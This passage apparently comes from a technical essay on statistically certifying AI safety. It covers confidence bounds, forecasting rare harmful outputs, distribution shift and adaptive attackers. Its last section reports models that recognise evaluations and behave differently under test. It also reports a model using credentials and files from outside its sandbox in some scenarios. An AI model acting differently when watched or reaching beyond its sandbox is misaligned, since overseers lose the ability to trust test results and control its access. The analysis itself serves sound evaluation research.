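The gap widens for longer campaigns. To certify a completion risk of 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, the tester needs about 1,200 clean test attempts if a failure erases all progress and about 16 million if it erases none. Many tasks fall between these cases because the agent can save its work at checkpoints. Given many attempts, an agent will almost certainly get through a short stretch between checkpoints. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that, when the risk is small and the budget is large, the best plan is to test the milestones in the longer stretches equally and the others hardly at all.

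All of these results rely on a link between the test and deployment that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. After any history, the agent's chance of passing its next milestone must be no higher than the chance measured from the prepared state. An average over histories is not enough. Suppose 8.8% of campaigns begin with a prompt that unlocks the model, and all attempts succeed in those campaigns and fail in the others. If each test attempt starts a new campaign, the success probability at every milestone is 8.8%, as in the calculation. But the deployed agent completes the task in four attempts 8.8% of the time, instead of 0.006%.

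The assumption can also fail if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if it reaches a milestone with useful notes that the prepared state lacks. The calculation further assumes the agent cannot skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route. The test data cannot show whether these assumptions hold.

The numbers in the example match published tests from 2024, in which Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided attempts at every milestone of a four-part task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their result as a conditional calculation and make no claim about how safe those models were. They are right to do so, because the original testers designed the milestones to estimate one complete run, not a campaign.

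### One interval in the proof, another in the software

Bhardwaj addresses routine testing, where a developer checks whether an agent still works after a change. The software runs the agent n times and computes a two-sided Wilson interval for its pass rate. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above a threshold, "fail" if the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. For example, if the threshold is 85% and 90% of trials succeed, the verdict is "inconclusive" after 100 trials and "pass" after 200.

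The third verdict is sensible because it separates a lack of evidence from a bad result. The stated guarantee bounds the probability of each kind of wrong verdict. The formal proof uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, but the software bases its verdict on the Wilson interval, which does not provide this guarantee.

The difference is usually harmless for false passes, because the two-sided interval puts only half of δ on each side, which leaves some room for error. An agent just below the threshold that 100 clean trials would meet has at most a 2.3% chance of a false pass. This chance exceeds 5% only in very small tests. With five clean trials, for example, it is 5.8%.

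False failures can be much more common than the guarantee allows. Suppose an agent that succeeds exactly 99% of the time is tested in 17 trials against a threshold of 99%. One unsuccessful trial is enough to put the whole Wilson interval below the threshold, and this agent has at least one unsuccessful trial in 15.7% of tests. The software would wrongly fail it about three times as often as δ = 5% permits. The Clopper-Pearson interval would give an inconclusive verdict after one unsuccessful trial. A false failure wastes a developer's time and does not release an unsafe agent, but using the interval from the proof would easily fix the problem.

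Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks, at a total cost of $227. These experiments could not have revealed the problem, because every model had a 100% pass rate on every task in the main comparison of testing methods, so no agent was close enough to the threshold to receive a wrong verdict. A sequential version of the test stopped after 22 trials instead of 100, which Bhardwaj reports as a saving of 78%. However, 22 trials without a failure give an upper bound of 12.7% on the failure rate at δ = 5%, compared with 3.0% for 100.

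In the same comparison, another method reportedly detected changes in behaviour 86% of the time. It summarizes each run by features such as its length and the tools it used, then compares the summaries. But the experiments with deliberately damaged agents were still in preparation, and without them it is hard to tell a detection from a false alarm.

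## From test bounds to deployed systems

A certified violation rate of 1 in 10,000 still allows 100,000 violations in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write that deployed language models receive billions of queries a day, so a large service could have that many violations within a day.

Whether that is tolerable depends on the violation. If it is a rude answer, it may be. If it is working instructions for a weapon, one may be too many, and the number that matters is the chance of at least one violation in N independent uses:

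1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each use of a system fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 1 in 10,000, this chance is 1% for 100 uses, 63% for 10,000 and over 99.99% for 100,000. Keeping it at 1% over a billion uses would require p to be about 1 in 100 billion, and certifying that rate at 95% confidence would take about 300 billion trials without a failure. The formula may not hold if the uses are not independent, but by the union bound the chance is still at most N × p.

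### The limits of reliability testing

After 1,000 trials without a violation, the exact 95% upper bound on the violation rate is 0.299%. A policy with exactly that rate has a 95% chance of at least one violation in the next 1,000 uses. A clean test therefore rules out very little about a deployment of the same length. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of any violation during deployment is at most 5%, the clean test has to be about 58 times as long as the deployment.

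In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered systems such as flight controls, where the target can be one failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, certifying that takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock similarly calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers in the United States.

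Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of reducing the testing needed by running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying requires the programs to fail independently, and confirming that takes as much testing as before. A language model with a safety filter has the same problem. Suppose the model commits a violation in 1 of 10,000 answers and the filter misses 1 violation in 100. The product is 1 in a million, but only if the 1% holds for the violations this model produces. Showing that requires the filter to catch about 300 such violations with no misses. To produce them, the model has to give about 3 million answers, the same number needed to test the combined system directly.

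*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a Bayesian version of the argument. Someone who starts with no useful information and then sees t failure-free hours should give about even odds of another t. For independent trials with a uniform prior on the failure probability p, after n clean trials the chance that the next N are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). After 1,000 clean trials, the chance of no failure is about 50% over the next 1,000 uses and about 1% over the next 100,000.

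A later reply, Strigini and Povyakalo's *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013), allows for some prior probability that the software has no faults, based on other evidence such as a formal proof. If that probability is 90%, then after n clean trials the chance that the next n are also clean is at least 97%, whatever failure rates the prior assigns to faulty software. The chance of a clean record never falls below 90%, however long the deployment lasts.

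This works much better for an enforced spending cap or a permission check than for the model itself. A sampler that gives every token some probability can produce any text, so p is not exactly zero. Nazeri and colleagues used tree search to prove a positive lower bound on p for one prompt.

Language models are much cheaper to test than aircraft. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, generating 3 billion answers of 500 tokens each would cost $1.5 million, which a large developer could afford. But the developer would also need 3 billion independent prompts that represent real use, and a judge that misses few violations. For language models, the prompts are probably the harder constraint.

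### Forecasting the worst queries

A test that found no violations in 900 prompts, with one answer each, does not show how close any prompt came to producing one. Jones and colleagues get more information from each prompt by estimating its elicitation probability, which is the single-prompt violation rate R(x) for one chosen behaviour. In most experiments, they calculate the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful text, which takes a single pass through the model. In a smaller experiment, they sample 100 or 500 answers per query and count those that contain a keyword that signals the behaviour.

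They then extrapolate the upper tail. Let Q(n) be the level that 1 query in n exceeds, so that Q(90,000) is roughly the worst elicitation probability to expect among 90,000 queries. The method converts each probability to a score, −ln(−ln R(x)). Extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test. In terms of probabilities, it says that

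−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where the fit determines C and k.

For example, suppose 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of this threshold rises from −6 to −4, so its size shrinks by a third when n grows tenfold. If that rate continues, the forecast is about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000.

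The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and another language model wrote the queries. Jones and colleagues used 900 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 deployed queries, and 86% of these misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of their worst-query forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the scores instead of using only the top ten.

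The average relative error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, but many of the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. In the smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

Besides the risk from the worst query, Jones and colleagues forecast the chance that at least one of n deployed queries produces the harmful text. This chance can be high even when each query looks safe on its own. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the overall chance is 63%.

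These results are forecasts and not bounds because they have no error probability δ that holds for every distribution. They depend on the straight line continuing beyond the data. Suppose 1 query in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that always produces a violation, while all the others follow the line. A test of 900 queries misses the phrase 98% of the time, and the forecast is then the same as if the phrase did not exist. But the phrase has an 83% chance of appearing in 90,000 deployed queries. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work.

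A valid bound from the same 900 queries is much weaker than the forecast. With 95% confidence, at most 0.33% of queries have an elicitation probability above the highest one in the test. About 300 of 90,000 deployed queries could therefore exceed that maximum, and the bound does not limit by how much. The forecast is more useful for deciding which behaviours to investigate before a release, but it cannot replace δ in a safety claim.

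### When use differs from the test

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployed queries come from the same distribution, as do all the bounds on p. If the distributions differ, a correction is available for losses between 0 and 1:

deployed rate ≤ tested rate + TV.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. For 0/1 losses, the inequality follows directly because a violation is an event. For a graded loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss is the average, over thresholds from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds the threshold. Each of these probabilities changes by at most TV, so their average does too.

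Suppose 2% of the company's real requests come from a source that its test pool lacked, and the rest match the pool. TV is then at most 2%, and the upper bound rises from 1.05% to 3.05%. For a certified rate of 1 in 10,000, the same shift raises the bound from 0.01% to 2.01%, about 200 times as high. A small change in the requests can therefore affect the bound far more than the choice between two concentration inequalities.

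The tester rarely knows TV. Two samples of long prompts will have almost no texts in common even if they come from the same distribution, so counting matches doesn't help estimate it. Comparing simple features, such as topic and length, can only underestimate the distance, because the distributions may agree on every measured feature and differ on an unmeasured one.

A limit on relative frequency is more useful for rare violations. If no kind of request is more than W times as common in use as in the test distribution, the deployed violation rate is at most W times the tested rate. With W = 3, a tested rate of 0.01% means a deployed rate of at most 0.03%. But W is infinite if some kind of request occurs in use and never in the test distribution.

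The company could instead draw its trials from real traffic. If it reviews 30,000 random answers from last month and finds no violations, it can certify a violation rate of at most 1 in 10,000 for that month. People must use the system before the company has the bound, so this method suits a gradual release better than a decision about whether to release at all. Jones and colleagues point out that data from a small beta test also don't account for changes over time.

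Li (2026) tested what happens to risk control when the data change in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*. Language models classified network traffic, and a conformal method gave each item a set of labels that should contain the correct one at least 90% of the time. Li calibrated six models on one dataset and ran them on another, then swapped the datasets, which made 12 cases of 2,000 items each. None of the sets contained the correct label in any of the 12 cases.

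Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this, since in one case the model's top prediction was still correct 78% of the time. The thresholds were set using data on which the models' confidence was close to 100%. One model's threshold for including a label was 98.8%, but on the new data its confidence in the correct label never exceeded 86.6%, so the correct label was never included.

The failure was visible because 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. An agent that hands empty sets to a person would have been useless but mostly not dangerous. In the 96% case, however, the remaining 4% of sets contained only wrong labels, and nothing flagged them as failures. There can be even less warning when a model is overconfident. Llama3.1-8B, for example, kept answering questions that invite popular misconceptions.

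In *ToolChain-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) studied agents whose search results and tools get worse over time. Their method scores every step of a run, combines the scores, and accepts the run only if the total risk is low enough. Otherwise it intervenes, for instance by searching again or asking a person. It controls the share of all runs that are accepted and contain a failure at any step, with a limit of 8%.

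In their most realistic experiment, an agent without a language model answered questions about public text passages by retrieving a passage and sometimes calling a counting tool. Halfway through, the tasks became harder and retrieval became less reliable. A rule that scored only the final answer then had a risk of 35.5%, and a rule that scored the whole run but did not adapt had a risk of 22.9%. The full method, which also gives more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current ones, had a risk of 5.5%, but it intervened on 86% of tasks.

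That 5.5% is a share of all tasks. The method accepted only about 14% of them, so roughly 40% of the runs it accepted contained a failure. It kept the overall failure rate low largely by accepting few tasks, and a user who sees only the accepted answers would not consider the system reliable.

The theorem behind the method also holds only approximately once conditions change. It adds a term for drift, equal to the distance between the old and new runs multiplied by a constant that limits how fast risk can change with distance. Both the distance and the constant must be estimated. In one simulation, the estimated margin for drift and sampling error was 67.5 percentage points, while the measured risk was 0.3%. Opoku and Banahene accept that after a change no method can certify the same risk level without an assumption that connects the old data to the new. They recommend treating a large margin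 as a warning to intervene more or recalibrate, which is sensible.

### Users who search for failures

An attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase the request and try again. Each new prompt then depends on the model's earlier answers, so the distribution of prompts depends on the policy, and the tester has no fixed distribution to sample. If the developer patches one weakness, attackers move to another, and the old test prompts no longer represent their attacks.

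Successful attacks also spread. Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 in the company's pool gets a harmful answer, and someone publishes one of those prompts. If 1% of the next billion requests are copies of it and it always works, they produce 10 million violations instead of the 100,000 that the certified rate allows. The bound is still correct for the original pool, but it no longer applies to the requests users send.

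The martingale inequalities do not solve this, because they cover only the situations that the test reached, and a later attacker may reach others. For the same reason, the milestone certificates needed their own assumption to link test and deployment.

A tester can still make a valid claim about a specified attacker. If an automated attack program has a fixed budget of 500 attempts per campaign and starts each campaign from scratch, each campaign counts as one trial. If 100 independent campaigns all fail, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the program's chance of success in a campaign is at most 3.0%. This bound does not apply to a cleverer program or to a person who starts from the published results.

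Jones and colleagues study only attackers who do not adapt. They describe using optimization to search for failures as a complementary approach with its own errors. It can find prompts too unusual for any user to send, and it can miss real weaknesses if it searches in the wrong place.

### Models that recognize tests

The last gap arises when the model can tell test prompts from real ones, even if they closely resemble each other. The UK AI Security Institute's December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), draws on the institute's tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

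The 96% is the share of runs in which the model considered the possibility that it was in a test. It does not measure how often the model concluded that it was, how often it has the same suspicion in real use, or whether the suspicion changed its behavior.

A simple model separates these questions. Let s_test and s_use be the shares of runs in which the model suspects a test, and let v₁ and v₀ be its violation rates with and without that suspicion. If v₁ and v₀ are the same in the test and in use, then

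deployed rate − tested rate = (s_test − s_use) × (v₀ − v₁).

Recognition biases the test only if the model suspects a test more or less often in testing than in real use, and its violation rate changes when it does. For example, suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of test runs (s_test) and 10% of deployed runs (s_use), and commits violations in 1% of runs when it suspects nothing and in none when it suspects a test. The tested rate is then 0.04% and the deployed rate is 0.9%, more than 20 times as high.

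Suspicion also leaves fewer trials for estimating v₀. If the model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 clean trials, only the other 40 count, and the exact upper bound on v₀ is 7.2% instead of the 0.3% that all 1,000 would give.

In the best measurement of the gap so far, *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports that some of its models respect warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, the opposite of what most people fear. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the success rates of six models were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower on a test of whether they respect warnings than in similar cases from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The article also reports that, depending on the model, mentions of being evaluated appeared in the written reasoning for 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to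 23.5% of real ones.

The models' guesses about what the test measured seem to explain part of this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The guesses weren't randomly assigned, so the cases that led to wrong guesses may also have been harder. The matching between test and production was also approximate. Still, the study shows that recognizing a test doesn't necessarily make a model look safer than it is.

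Other developers have published less about the size of the effect. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent draws, the 95% upper bound would be about 3.9%, so sampling error would add less than one percentage point. OpenAI's gaps between test and production were at least ten times as large as that. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2's real-world behaviour is harder to predict because the model often suspects that it is being tested.

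In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of that effect. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity in transcripts of automated audits and found signs in 43% of them that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. This is stronger evidence than a mention of testing in the model's written reasoning, but a reader cannot correct the violation rate without knowing which way awareness changed the choices.

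A model may also recognize a test without showing it in the text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company is trying to make its tests more realistic, for example by building scenarios from real internal transcripts. Realism helps by bringing s_test closer to s_use. However, OpenAI warns that an environment that looked real to one generation of models may be easily identified as artificial by the next.

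A test that gives the wrong violation rate can still be useful for comparing models. In OpenAI's study, the models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in production.
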